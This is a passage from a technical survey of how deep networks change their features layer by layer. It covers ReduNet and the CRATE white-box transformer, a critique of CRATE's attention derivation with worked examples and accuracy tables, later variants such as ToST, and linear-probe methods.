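When estimates replace the true labels in the first row, the formula with $\lambda = 1$ gives each vector a 74% chance of belonging to its own class. The angle then grows only to 47.2°, and the layer gain falls from 0.037 to 0.011. If the estimate were 50–50, the angle would shrink to 41.5° and ΔR would fall to 0.151, because half of the compression would pull each vector towards the wrong class and outweigh the expansion. In this example, the classes move apart only if the estimate for the correct class is above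 about 64%.

### What the layer curves show

With true labels and a small enough step, each layer must raise ΔR on the training features unless the gradient along the sphere is zero. The increase is not guaranteed with estimated labels or larger steps, so the team computed ΔR after every layer to check for it.

Their simplest test used three clusters of 500 random points each, drawn from Gaussian distributions in three dimensions and projected onto a sphere. They built 2,000 layers with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. ΔR converged stably, each class contracted to a single cluster, and new points from the same distributions ended up in the same places. They say in a footnote that a couple of hundred layers would have been enough, but they used 2,000 to show that such a deep network remains stable.

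The tests on MNIST also required that rotating or shifting a digit not change its class, so the team treated every rotated or shifted copy of an image as another member of its class. For cyclic shifts, $E$ and $C_j$ then automatically become convolutions, which image networks normally use by design. However, all the shifts of one image can span the entire space and leave no room for separate class subspaces, so the team first passed the images through random filters, which give a larger space.

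For rotation, they sampled each image on a circular grid, so that rotating the digit shifted the samples. They built a 40-layer network from 100 training images, ten per digit, and tested it on another 100. ΔR increased with depth on both sets. ΔR also increased with depth in a 25-layer network for shifted digits, built from the same number of images. In both networks, the training images and their rotated or shifted copies ended up in ten nearly orthogonal subspaces.

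The rise in rate reduction on training images mainly confirms that the step size and the estimated labels were good enough, because the layers are built to increase it. The rise on test images is stronger evidence, since those images were not used to set the weights. But with only ten images per digit and thousands of features, part of the rise could come from the small sample, and the team shows no curves with shuffled labels to rule this out.

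### Training a constructed network further

The team also used ReduNet as a starting point for ordinary training. They used 500 images to build 30 layers for shifted digits. For the trained versions, they added a final classification layer and ran backpropagation with cross-entropy loss on the whole MNIST training set.

| Network | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Constructed, no backpropagation | 0.898 |
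| Random starting weights, then backpropagation | 0.932 |
| Constructed weights, then backpropagation | 0.978 |

The first two rows don't show which method is better, because the constructed network used far fewer images and a different classifier. The last two networks differ only in their starting weights. Starting from the constructed weights cut the error from 6.8% to 2.2%, which suggests the construction put useful structure into the layers. Each accuracy is a single number, without a range over repeated runs.

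Backpropagation changes the matrices to lower cross-entropy, and afterwards $E$ and $C_j$ no longer satisfy the formulas that made each layer a gradient ascent step on ΔR. Finding out whether the layers of the 0.978 network still raise ΔR would require measuring it again layer by layer. *ReduNet* reports the accuracy of the trained networks but not ΔR after each layer. The later ReduNet studies in this section don't report it for trained networks either, because none of them runs backpropagation through the ReduNet layers. Any interpretation of a trained layer as a compression step depends on whether such layers still raise ΔR. Researchers have measured this more thoroughly in the transformer CRATE.

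### Depth as a number of steps

Engineers usually choose a network's depth by trying several and comparing accuracy. In ReduNet, the depth is the number of ascent steps, and *ReduNet* proposes stopping when additional layers give diminishing returns. In the worked example, that would be around layer 10.

A weakness of the rule is that a gain can be small for reasons unrelated to the quality of the features. Wu and colleagues started with a step size of 0.5 and multiplied it by 0.933 at every layer. By layer 50 the step is about 0.016, and by layer 200 it is below one millionth. ΔR has to level off under such a schedule, whether or not it is near its maximum.

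The number of layers needed also depends heavily on how the steps are taken. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Adaptive ReduNet via Hyperspherical Manifold Learning*, gave ReduNet and their own variant the same 512 input features from three sets of small photographs. ReduNet needed 900 to 1,000 layers before its objective levelled off, while the variant needed about 35.

Part of each ordinary step points along the feature vector itself, and rescaling the vector to length 1 discards that part. What remains may turn the vector very little, especially where the gradient is small. The variant's main change is to remove the lengthwise part first and then turn each vector by a chosen angle, between about 6° and 11° per layer in the main experiments. It leaves a vector in place if the remaining gradient is negligible. The variant also uses a slightly different formula for the coding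 rate, so its ΔR values are not comparable with ReduNet's. But a second baseline with the variant's formula and ordinary steps also took about 1,000 layers, which suggests that a layer of the original ReduNet contributes little partly because its step is short.

Zhenglin Huang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the step and the stopping threshold, every layer of their variant raises the objective until the process ends. Their practical settings did not meet those conditions, and the objective occasionally dipped slightly after levelling off, first at layer 35 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 216 on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy settled after roughly 5 to 10 layers, so most of the later gains in ΔR did not visibly change the labels.

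### When the estimated classes are wrong

The even-split case in the worked example has a counterpart in real data. In *ESS-ReduNet*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built ReduNet for recordings with and without epileptic seizures, using 1,456 samples of each. For roughly the first 500 layers, the estimates placed samples of one class in the other, so the network compressed them towards the wrong subspace. The next layer computed its matrices from these worse features. After 2,000 layers, the estimates were still wrong for 495 samples, about one in six.

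Xiaojie Yu and colleagues counted how often the estimates confused each pair of classes and used Bayes' rule to correct them. The correction stays in the network and works on test inputs too. Building the network with the true labels would make test features follow a different path from the training features that set the later weights, because test inputs have no labels. Yu and colleagues also gave expansion up to ten times its normal weight while errors remained. On the seizure data, the wrong assignments disappeared by layer 19.

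| Data set | ΔR, ReduNet | ΔR, corrected | Accuracy, ReduNet | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 246 | 661 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Covertype | 108 | 296 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Gas | 147 | 890 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Musk | 482 | 624 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The accuracies are for a support vector machine, a standard classifier, applied to the final features. A higher ΔR came with much better classification on the first two data sets, but on the gas data ΔR grew sixfold with no improvement in accuracy. With the extra weight on expansion, the layers no longer follow the gradient of ΔR, yet they reached a higher ΔR than layers that approximate that gradient using poor estimates of the classes.

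The seizure data also show a second problem with stopping when ΔR levels off. ReduNet's ΔR was flat after about 2,000 layers, but the rank of the feature matrices (the number of dimensions they span) kept falling. Xiaojie Yu and colleagues therefore suggest also monitoring the condition number of the matrices that each layer inverts, which is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. The condition number had stabilised by about layer 1,600.

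### Why ReduNet did not scale

Each layer stores one expansion matrix and $k$ compression matrices, one for each class. All are of size $d \times d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so $L$ layers need $L(k+1)d^2$ numbers. For CIFAR-10, with 512 features and ten classes, 1,000 layers need about 2.9 billion numbers and 35 layers need about 100 million. With 100 classes, the 1,000-layer network would need about 26 billion. The design would be impractical for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words in which each word is a class.

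Wu and colleagues worked closer to the raw images, applying five random filters to each CIFAR-10 picture to get 5,120 features. They built 50 layers, which by the same formula hold about 14 billion numbers. The network's accuracy on the ten classes was 53.9%. They attribute this low accuracy partly to limited computing resources and the small set of random filters.

The ReduNet paper points to a more basic limit: the basic version should work when each class already lies close to a linear subspace or a Gaussian distribution, a condition that photographs of cats don't meet. Later work has mostly avoided the problem by training a conventional network first. Zhenglin Huang and colleagues put four convolutional blocks in front of their constructed layers and trained the blocks with backpropagation, using cross-entropy with a small reward for ΔR. On CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 pictures with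 reduced ImageNet ones, the convolutional blocks alone reached 76.8% accuracy. Adding three constructed layers raised this by about two percentage points, to just over 78.6%, while adding 50 layers of the original ReduNet instead left it at about 77%. The convolutional blocks, whose structure is not derived from rate reduction, therefore turned pixels into separable features almost entirely by themselves.

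## Transformers derived from sparse rate reduction, and tests of the derivation

ReduNet needs labelled data to calculate its weights, and every layer needs a separate matrix for every class. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* also turns optimisation steps into layers but removes both requirements. Its network, CRATE (for "coding rate transformer"), groups tokens by subspaces instead of classes, and learns the subspaces by backpropagation. A CRATE layer closely resembles an ordinary transformer layer, so a sound derivation would help explain what attention and MLPs do. But the derivation relies on several approximations, and one of them can reverse attention's intended effect on the coding rate.

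### From classes to subspaces

Let $Z$ hold the $m$ tokens of one image, one for each patch, with $d$ features each, and suppose that each token lies near one of $K$ subspaces of $p$ dimensions. The matrix $U_k$ has $p$ perpendicular columns of length 1 that span subspace $k$, so $U_k^\top Z$ contains the coordinates of all the tokens after projection onto that subspace. The subspace coding rate is the sum of the coding rates of these projections:

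$$R^c(Z;U)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\big(I+\gamma\,U_k^\top ZZ^\top U_k\big),\qquad \gamma=\frac{p}{m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here γ is a single constant, unrelated to the class shares $\gamma_j$ in ReduNet. Every token enters all $K$ terms, but if the subspaces are orthogonal, a token that lies in one of them adds nothing to the terms for the other subspaces.

Rate reduction is again $R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)$, but zero no longer has the meaning it had with classes. Suppose the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the feature space. If $R^c$ used the same constant as $R$, a standard inequality for determinants would prevent the difference from being positive. It can be positive only because $R^c$ has $p$ where $R$ has $d$, which amounts to allowing an error of $\varepsilon^2$ in each of the $K$ projections, or $K$ times as much in total. Changes between layers are therefore more informative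 than the value itself.

Rotating all the features and subspaces together leaves this difference unchanged. To favour features that line up with individual neurons, CRATE adds a penalty and maximises the sparse rate reduction,

$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\|Z\|_0,$$

where $\|Z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $Z$ and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Two classes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have half their entries equal to zero. Rotating them by 45° leaves no zeros, so the penalty doubles.

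### Attention as a compression step

A CRATE layer has two parts. Attention should lower $R^c$, and a second step should deal with $R$ and the penalty. For attention, the starting point is the gradient

$$\frac{\partial R^c}{\partial Z}=\gamma\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z\,(I+\gamma M_k)^{-1},\qquad M_k=Z^\top U_kU_k^\top Z.$$

The entries of $M_k$ are the inner products between tokens after projection onto subspace $k$, so a large entry means that two tokens are long and point the same way there. A small enough step against this gradient must lower $R^c$ unless the gradient is zero. To avoid the costly inverse and arrive at attention, the CRATE team make three approximations:

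1. They replace $(I+\gamma M_k)^{-1}$ with $I-\gamma M_k$, the first two terms of its series. This is accurate only when the eigenvalues of $\gamma M_k$ are well below 1.
2. They replace the remaining $M_k$ with $\mathrm{softmax}(M_k)$, which turns each column into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token then interacts mainly with tokens that resemble it.
3. They replace $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z$ with $Z$. This is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular and fill the space.

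A step of size $\kappa$ then gives

$$Y=(1-\kappa\gamma)Z+\kappa\gamma^2 S,\qquad S=\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(M_k).$$

The sum $S$ is a form of multi-head attention, with one head per subspace. An ordinary head uses three separate matrices to compute queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine the weights between tokens, and the head uses those weights to average the values. In $S$, each head uses a single matrix $U_k$ for all three.

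The derived formula shrinks every token by the factor $1-\kappa\gamma$ and then adds the attention term. The layer the paper finally defines, $Y=Z+\text{attention}$, omits the shrinking factor. This omission makes the layer look like the usual residual block and led to the later dispute. The code also departs from the derivation by using a freely trained matrix $W$, instead of $U_k$, to return each head's result to the full feature space.

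### Sparse coding in place of the MLP

The second part of the layer should increase $R(Z)-\lambda\|Z\|_0$. Calculating the gradient of $R$ would require another matrix inverse, so this step instead uses a trainable $d\times d$ matrix $D$, called a dictionary, to approximate $Y$ as $DZ'$, where the new features $Z'$ have few nonzero entries. If the columns of $D$ are nearly perpendicular and of length 1, multiplying by $D$ is nearly a rotation, so $R(Z')$ stays close to $R(Y)$. The step is therefore meant to preserve the spread of the features while making them sparser.

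Counting nonzero entries leads to a hard optimisation problem. The usual substitute is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and a standard method for the resulting problem is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. CRATE uses one ISTA step, starting from $Y$ itself and allowing no negative entries:

$$Z'=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Y+\eta D^\top(Y-DY)-\eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\big).$$

The term $Y-DY$ is the error from using $Y$ as its own sparse code. The step corrects for part of that error, subtracts a small threshold from every entry, and sets negative entries to zero. If $D$ is orthogonal and $\eta=1$, the formula reduces to $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top Y-\lambda\mathbf{1})$, which is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) followed by a threshold.

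This half of the derivation is less rigorous than the first, and the CRATE team describe the link to sparse coding as heuristic. In an appendix, they derive a similar formula directly from $R$, but they assume that the tokens entering the step are perpendicular and of length 1. Under that assumption, the gradient of $R$ only lengthens the tokens, so neither version shows how the layer would spread out tokens that are bunched together.

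### What training optimises, and the first layer measurements

Each CRATE layer has its own subspaces and dictionary. For image classification, training learns them by minimizing cross-entropy. A linear classifier predicts the label from the last layer's output for an extra token, which is added to the patch tokens at the input. The loss does not include sparse rate reduction, so the learned subspaces and dictionaries may not improve it.

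The CRATE team therefore ran 1,000 ImageNet images through a trained CRATE-Small and measured $R^c$ after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA step. On average, both usually fell from layer to layer. The share of nonzero entries rose again at the last layer, which they attribute to the linear classifier that follows. The other model sizes behaved similarly. An untrained network did not lower the two measures effectively, and the fall became much clearer during training.

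This is a real finding about the trained network, but it is less closely connected to the derivation. The features pass through both an attention step and an ISTA step between measurements of $R^c$, so the curve cannot show which step lowered the rate. The team also did not plot $R$, so a fall in $R^c$ could mean that the token vectors had moved closer to their subspaces or merely that they had all become shorter.

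In the same 2023 tests, CRATE's accuracy was close to that of a standard vision transformer at small scale. CRATE-Base classified 70.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.4% for ViT-Small, which has a similar number of weights. CRATE gained little from being larger at that time. CRATE-Large had more than three times as many weights as CRATE-Base but reached only 71.3%.

### The missing first-order term

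Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, argue that the attention step CRATE defines raises the subspace coding rate. Their argument concerns the eigenvalues of $I+\gamma M_k$. Each eigenvalue $\mu$ adds $\frac{1}{2}\log\mu$ to $R^c$, and near $\mu=1$,

$$\log\mu\approx(\mu-1)-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-1)^2.$$

Compression should make the eigenvalues $\mu$ smaller. Gradient descent on the first term does this, because the term grows with $\mu$. The second term becomes more negative as $\mu$ grows, so descent on that term alone makes the eigenvalues larger. The shrinking factor comes from the first term and the attention sum from the second, so a layer that drops the factor and keeps the sum increases the eigenvalues.

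One token with a single feature $s$ is enough to check this. With one subspace and $\gamma=1$, the subspace coding rate is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1+s^2)$ and its gradient is $s/(1+s^2)$. The two-term series approximates this gradient as $s-s^3$. The table uses a step size of 0.1 and leaves out the softmax.

| Update | New $s$ from 0.5 | $R^c$ from $s=0.5$ | $R^c$ from $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.805 |
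| Exact gradient | 0.46 | 0.096 | 0.789 |
| Both terms of the series | 0.4625 | 0.097 | 1.024 |
| Second term only | 0.5125 | 0.117 | 1.090 |
| Second term only, sign reversed | 0.4875 | 0.107 | 0.446 |

At $s=0.5$, the result agrees with Hu and colleagues. The exact step and the two-term step with its shrinking factor both lower the rate, but the truncated step raises it. At $s=2$, keeping both terms no longer helps, because the series is accurate only for small $s^2$ and the two-term step has the wrong sign once $s^2$ exceeds 1.

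The softmax removes the guarantee even when the shrinking factor is present. Suppose two tokens lie at 1 and 3 on a line. The attention weights depend on inner products, so the longer token gets more weight, and the attention average for the token at 1 is about 2.8. A step of 0.1 moves that token to 1.18 and leaves the other almost where it was, which raises $R^c$ from 1.199 to 1.216. The CRATE derivation excludes this case because it assumes tokens of equal length.

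Hu and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 12 attention steps and no ISTA steps between them. The input was 196 random Gaussian tokens with 384 features, and each step had six random subspaces of 64 dimensions. They computed $R^c$ before and after each step, using that step's subspaces, and it rose every time. Following the exact gradient instead made it fall. Keeping both terms of the series still made it rise, as at $s=2$ in the table. The size of the tokens probably explains these increases. If the token entries have a variance of 1, the nonzero eigenvalues of $M_k$ lie between roughly 36 and 484, far outside the range where two terms are enough. For tokens of length 1, as in the derivation, these eigenvalues would lie between about 0.1 and 1.3.

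### How much the missing factor matters

Dropping the shrinking factor affects the tokens' lengths more than their directions. Taking the factor outside the brackets gives

$$(1-\kappa\gamma)Z+\kappa\gamma^2S=(1-\kappa\gamma)\Big(Z+\frac{\kappa\gamma^2}{1-\kappa\gamma}S\Big).$$

When $\kappa\gamma$ is below 1, the additive version with a slightly larger step size produces tokens that point in the same directions as those from the version with the factor, but are longer. In CRATE's published code, each token then goes through layer normalisation, which subtracts the token's mean and rescales it to a standard length. The extra length therefore has almost no effect on what the network computes later, but it does affect $R^c$, which, like ΔR, grows when the features grow.

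Hu and colleagues are right that the step as written does not descend the subspace coding rate. However, their simulation applies attention without normalisation, so it does not show whether a complete layer compresses the tokens relative to their length. Training could also give the matrix $W$ the opposite sign to the bases it replaces, which would turn the addition into a subtraction. Finding out what a trained CRATE layer does would require measuring $R^c$ before and after attention, with the tokens on a common scale.

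### Tests of four versions

Hu and colleagues trained four 12-layer versions of CRATE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to test whether a more faithful step makes a better network. CRATE-C follows the published formula, with the subspace bases as the output matrix. CRATE-N subtracts the attention term instead of adding it, which lowers $R^c$ in the one-feature example. CRATE-T adds the term but transposes the output matrix, a change that has no justification in terms of compression. The fourth version is CRATE as its designers implemented it, with the freely trained $W$.

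| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| CRATE-N | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| CRATE-T | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| CRATE | 86.67 | 62.40 |

Correcting the sign improved accuracy by almost five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost twelve on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with better compression making a better classifier, but part of CRATE-N's advantage may have nothing to do with compression, since nearly any replacement for the derived output matrix improved on CRATE-C. Transposing the output matrix helped more than correcting the sign, without adding any weights. Leaving the matrix out (by using the identity matrix) gave 83.18% on CIFAR-10, and a fixed random matrix gave 80.73%. In the slides for their paper, Hu and colleagues conclude that sparse rate reduction is a possible basis for designing such models but "not necessarily principled".

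They then measured whole layers, with both steps included, by computing

$$\lambda\|Z_\ell\|_0+R^c(Z_\ell;U_\ell)-R(Z_\ell)$$

on the training images, with $\lambda=0.1$. This is sparse rate reduction with the sign reversed, so lower is better. At random initialisation, the value fell almost steadily for the first nine layers and then rose over the remaining ones. The pattern was similar in all four versions.

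That similarity is a problem for the derivation. CRATE-C and CRATE-N start with attention steps of opposite sign, yet the measure falls in both, so something other than compression by attention must be responsible for much of the fall. Hu and colleagues suspect the ReLU in the ISTA step. Their suspicion is also plausible because the formula counts every nonzero entry in the matrix. With 196 tokens of 384 features, as in their simulation, setting 1% of the entries to zero lowers the total by about 75. To lower the total as much through $R^c$, a layer would have to reduce it by about 0.2 nats in each of 384 directions. The curve may therefore mostly track sparsity, which could be checked by plotting the three terms separately.

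During training, the value rose at every layer in every version except the last few layers of CRATE-C. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, and that training partly undoes this. They did not test that explanation directly, but the result shows that minimising cross-entropy can make the layer objective worse.

### Links to generalisation

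Hu and colleagues asked whether their measure, averaged over all layers, predicts how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. This generalisation gap is the validation loss minus the training loss. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the version, width, batch size, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off features during training), and stopped each one when its training loss reached 0.01.

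Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the networks by taking the share of pairs they order the same way and subtracting the share they order differently. For networks with 384 features, τ was 0.445, so the measure and the gap agreed on about 72% of pairs. Networks with a lower value of the measure, meaning a higher sparse rate reduction, tended to have a smaller gap. The best of more than twenty alternatives was the inverse of the margin (roughly, how far the correct class's score is above the next one), with a τ of 0.415. There were only about 32 networks of this size, so the difference amounts to around seven pairs out of nearly 500. For networks with 768 features, the measure again came first, with a τ of 0.407 against 0.337 for a measure of how flat the loss is around the trained weights.

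This correlation does not establish that a higher sparse rate reduction causes better generalisation. At width 384, τ was 0.714 when only the version of CRATE changed but −0.067 when only the batch size changed. A small gap also does not imply high accuracy, since an untrained network has almost no gap but does equally badly on training and new images. The correlation is compatible with the earlier finding about training because it compares trained networks with each other, whereas the earlier curves follow one network over time.

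A more direct test is to reward the objective during training. Hu and colleagues added the measure for the last layer to the cross-entropy loss with a small weight. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, but not by much:

| Version | Gain on CIFAR-10 (points) | Gain on CIFAR-100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| CRATE-N | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| CRATE-T | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| CRATE | 0.12 | 0.12 |

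The two most accurate versions gained so little that the gain could be random variation between training runs. Applying the penalty to a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered accuracy in all four versions, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10. If a higher sparse rate reduction were useful at every layer, this should have helped too.

### Why the two sets of curves seem to disagree

The CRATE team found that training makes the layers optimise their objectives better, while Hu and colleagues found that the objective gets worse at nearly every layer during training. Both can be right, because the first result is about how steeply the objective's value falls with depth and the second is about how high that value is. Suppose a measure has the values 100, 90 and 80 at three layers before training, and 200, 150 and 110 afterwards. Every value has gone up, but the fall from the first layer to the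 third has grown from 20 to 90.

The experiments also differ in most other respects, including model size and training procedure. One tracked $R^c$ and sparsity separately on ImageNet, and measured the coding rate halfway through each layer. The other tracked a sum that included $R$ on the much smaller CIFAR images, and measured it at the end of each layer.

Both also share the problem that each layer has its own subspaces, so a curve of $R^c(Z_\ell;U_\ell)$ is measured in a different basis at every layer. Suppose all tokens lie along the first of two axes, their squared lengths add up to 3, and $\gamma=1$. One layer's two subspaces are the lines at 45° to the axes, and the next layer's are the axes themselves. $R^c$ is $\ln 2.5=0.916$ in the first basis and $\frac{1}{2}\ln 4=0.693$ in the second, so the curve falls by 0.223 even if the second layer doesn't move any token.

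One can separate the two effects by evaluating the old features in the new basis:

$$\begin{aligned}R^c(Z_\ell;U_\ell)-R^c(Z_{\ell-1};U_{\ell-1})={}&\big[R^c(Z_\ell;U_\ell)-R^c(Z_{\ell-1};U_\ell)\big]\\&+\big[R^c(Z_{\ell-1};U_\ell)-R^c(Z_{\ell-1};U_{\ell-1})\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the change that layer $\ell$ makes to the features, and the second comes entirely from switching bases. Only the first tests the derivation. Hu and colleagues measured it in their simulation with random subspaces, but neither paper's curves for complete networks separate the two brackets. Layer gains normally add up to the total change across the network, but the first brackets do not, because each one uses a different basis. Making them add up requires one fixed set of subspaces for all layers, which may suit some layers badly.

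Training also changes the bases $U_k$. The derivation assumes that their columns have length 1, but in the published code the columns are ordinary weights that can grow. If they double in length, the squared projections quadruple and $R^c$ rises without any change in the features. Growing weights could therefore explain part of the rise that Hu and colleagues saw during training, unless one normalises the bases before measuring $R^c$.

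### Whether later designs repair the step

CRATE's designers do not seem to have published a point-by-point reply. In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues, who include members of the original team, repeat that each layer "consistently decreases" the compression and sparsity measures. Researchers have, however, changed the layer or the argument for it in several newer networks.

*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified the ISTA step as the reason CRATE gained so little from size. CRATE's square dictionary has one-eighth as many weights as an ordinary MLP. CRATE-α keeps CRATE's attention but gives the dictionary several times more columns, takes two ISTA steps instead of one, uses a second dictionary to produce the output, and adds a skip connection. After pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet, the Base model reached 83.2% on the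 standard ImageNet test and the Large model 85.1%, compared with 79.5% for the best earlier CRATE.

These changes solved much of the accuracy problem but moved the network further from the original objective. Each CRATE layer outputs the sparse code itself, whereas a CRATE-α layer multiplies the code by a dictionary and adds the skip connection to produce its output. The features passed to the next layer therefore need not be sparse, and counting their nonzero entries no longer tests whether the sparse coding step works.

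*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the additive step but gives a different reason for it. The paper treats each token as a signal inside its own subspace plus noise in the others. Its state measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the part inside the subspace divided by that of the part outside. Wang, Lu and colleagues prove that each attention step multiplies this ratio by $1+\eta\tau$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is a threshold between ½ and 1. The proof requires low noise, perpendicular subspaces that stay the same at every layer, and a softmax that sets small weights to zero.

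A small example shows how this fits with the objection by Hu and colleagues. Let a token have a signal of 1 in its own one-dimensional subspace and noise of 0.2 in another, with $\gamma=1$. A step with $\eta\tau=0.1$ increases the signal to 1.1 and leaves the noise unchanged. The signal-to-noise ratio improves from 5 to 5.5, but the coding rate $R^c$ rises from 0.366 to 0.416 because the token is longer. Normalising the token to its original length lowers $R^c$ to 0.365, slightly below its starting value.

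Wang and colleagues built networks from only attention and skip connections, with optional normalisation. Their image model reached 71.7% on ImageNet with 22 million weights, while a CRATE model with 39 million reached 79.5%. The gap suggests that the sparse-coding step, or the additional weights, contributes substantially to image classification.

The Token Statistics Transformer, or ToST, does repair the compression step. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Token Statistics Transformer*, replace each log-determinant with an upper bound that uses only the tokens' average squared size along a set of chosen directions. The bound is exact when those directions match the main directions of variation in the group. Its gradient needs no matrix inverse, so there is no series to cut short. With $m$ tokens, the update for token $j$ is

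$$z_j\leftarrow z_j-\frac{\tau}{m}\sum_k\Pi_{jk}\,U_kD_kU_k^\top z_j,$$

where $\tau$ is now the step size and $\Pi_{jk}$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to group $k$. The diagonal matrix $D_k$ has large entries for directions in which the group varies little. The step therefore removes a token's components in directions that its group barely uses and mostly preserves the rest. For a single feature, it is identical to the exact gradient step, which lowered the rate from 0.112 to 0.096.

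Wu and colleagues computed their compression measure at every layer of a trained ToST, using 500 training and 500 validation images from ImageNet, and found that it mostly decreased with depth. This supports the derivation better than CRATE's curves did, because the step now has the right sign. The evidence is still not conclusive, because the subspaces and estimated groups change at each layer and a conventional MLP acts on the features between attention steps.

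The small ToST reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for a standard vision transformer of similar size. As a language model, it had a loss of 3.20 on web text, compared with 2.84 for a slightly larger GPT-2. As with CRATE-N, a more faithful compression step did not produce the most accurate network. ToST's main practical advantage is that its computation grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically.

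*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the shrinking factor again. It assigns the expansion term $R$ to the training loss and leaves compression and sparsity to the layers. The loss comes from LeJEPA, a training method that needs no labels. Part of this loss pushes the final features towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, and Bai and colleagues prove that equal variance also maximises $R$ when the total variance is fixed. The training loss is therefore closer to the layer objective than in CRATE, where cross-entropy contains no part of that objective.

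Each layer in Bai and colleagues' network computes a weighted sum of the current tokens, the attention term, and a correction that keeps the tokens close to a sparse copy of themselves. The three weights start at values from the derivation and are then trained, but they stay nonnegative and sum to 1. Any weight on the other two terms therefore shrinks the contribution of the current tokens. When Bai and colleagues trained both networks with LeJEPA, theirs reached 88.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 31% fewer parameters than CRATE, which reached 89.18%. They compared accuracy and training loss, but not coding rates at each layer. Keeping the factor does not guarantee compression, as the example with tokens at 1 and 3 showed, so it remains unclear whether the trained attention steps lower $R^c$.

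## Probes, class separation, information and geometry measured layer by layer

Few networks are designed with an objective for each layer. To study the rest, researchers use state measures, which assume less about what a layer should do. They test how well a simple classifier works on a layer's features, or measure how tightly the classes cluster, how much information the features hold, or what shape the features form. These measures often give conflicting results for the same layer, usually because of how they work.

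### Linear probes

A linear probe is trained on one layer's features and a label for each input. It turns a feature vector $z$ into class probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz+b)$, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ to minimise cross-entropy. This minimisation has no poor local minima. The measurement is the probe's error rate on inputs outside its training set.

Alain and Bengio introduced the method. Besides their digit network, they probed a 50-layer residual network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet after each of its 16 residual blocks. They averaged each feature over all positions in the image to keep the probes small.

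| Location of the probe | Validation error |
|---|---|
| Input | 99% |
| Block 1 | 94% |
| Block 3 | 88% |
| Block 7 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth. It fell most at block 14, by ten percentage points. That block also increased the number of features from 1,024 to 2,048, which doubled the number of weights in its probe, so part of the improvement may come from the larger probe.

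Probe accuracy can rise with depth even though no layer can add information about the label, because a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the label. A layer computes its output from its input alone, so anything one can work out from the output one could also have worked out from the input. This is the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio illustrate it with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image data as hexadecimal digits. The printout has more information, but a person would recognize the danger quickly only from the photograph.

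The result therefore depends on the classifier. A powerful enough probe could learn the whole task from raw pixels, making every layer look equally good. A linear probe does not detect preparatory steps, such as those performed by the first layer in the earlier network for telling whether two bits differ. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* notes that some researchers favour the simplest probes, so that success reflects the features, while others favour the strongest, because a weak probe underestimates the information in a layer.

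### Checks on what a probe has learned

A probe with many weights can succeed by memorising its training examples. Control tasks test for this. For language models, a researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the features corresponds to these labels, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. If it does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task shows little about the layer.

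Reducing the number of features also limits memorising, but it can make layers harder to compare. For the Inception v3 network, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features. Some layers had only about 4,000 features and one had 426,320, so the probes used very different shares of each layer's features. Alain and Bengio found no fair solution to this.

Another check is to test the probe on a different kind of input. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to find where vision transformers represent whether each part of an image belongs to an object or to the background. Probes on early layers did better than chance on natural photographs but only about as well as chance on images designed to test generalisation, which suggests that they had relied on features that merely tend to accompany objects in photographs. Middle layers usually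 gave the best results.

A layer's probe accuracy can fall without the network getting worse. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) tracked probes at five depths of a vision transformer during training. Accuracy rose at every depth at first, but then the early layers lost some of their linear separability while the later layers kept improving. A ResNet-50 showed no such loss. One possible reason for the difference is that attention in the early layers of a transformer already combines distant parts of the image.

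### Scatter within and between classes

A layer can also improve the features by pulling each class together or by pushing the classes apart. Measuring this requires features and labels but no trained classifier. Let $\bar z_k$ be the mean of class $k$, $\bar z$ the mean of all $n$ vectors and $n_k$ the size of the class. The two scatter matrices are

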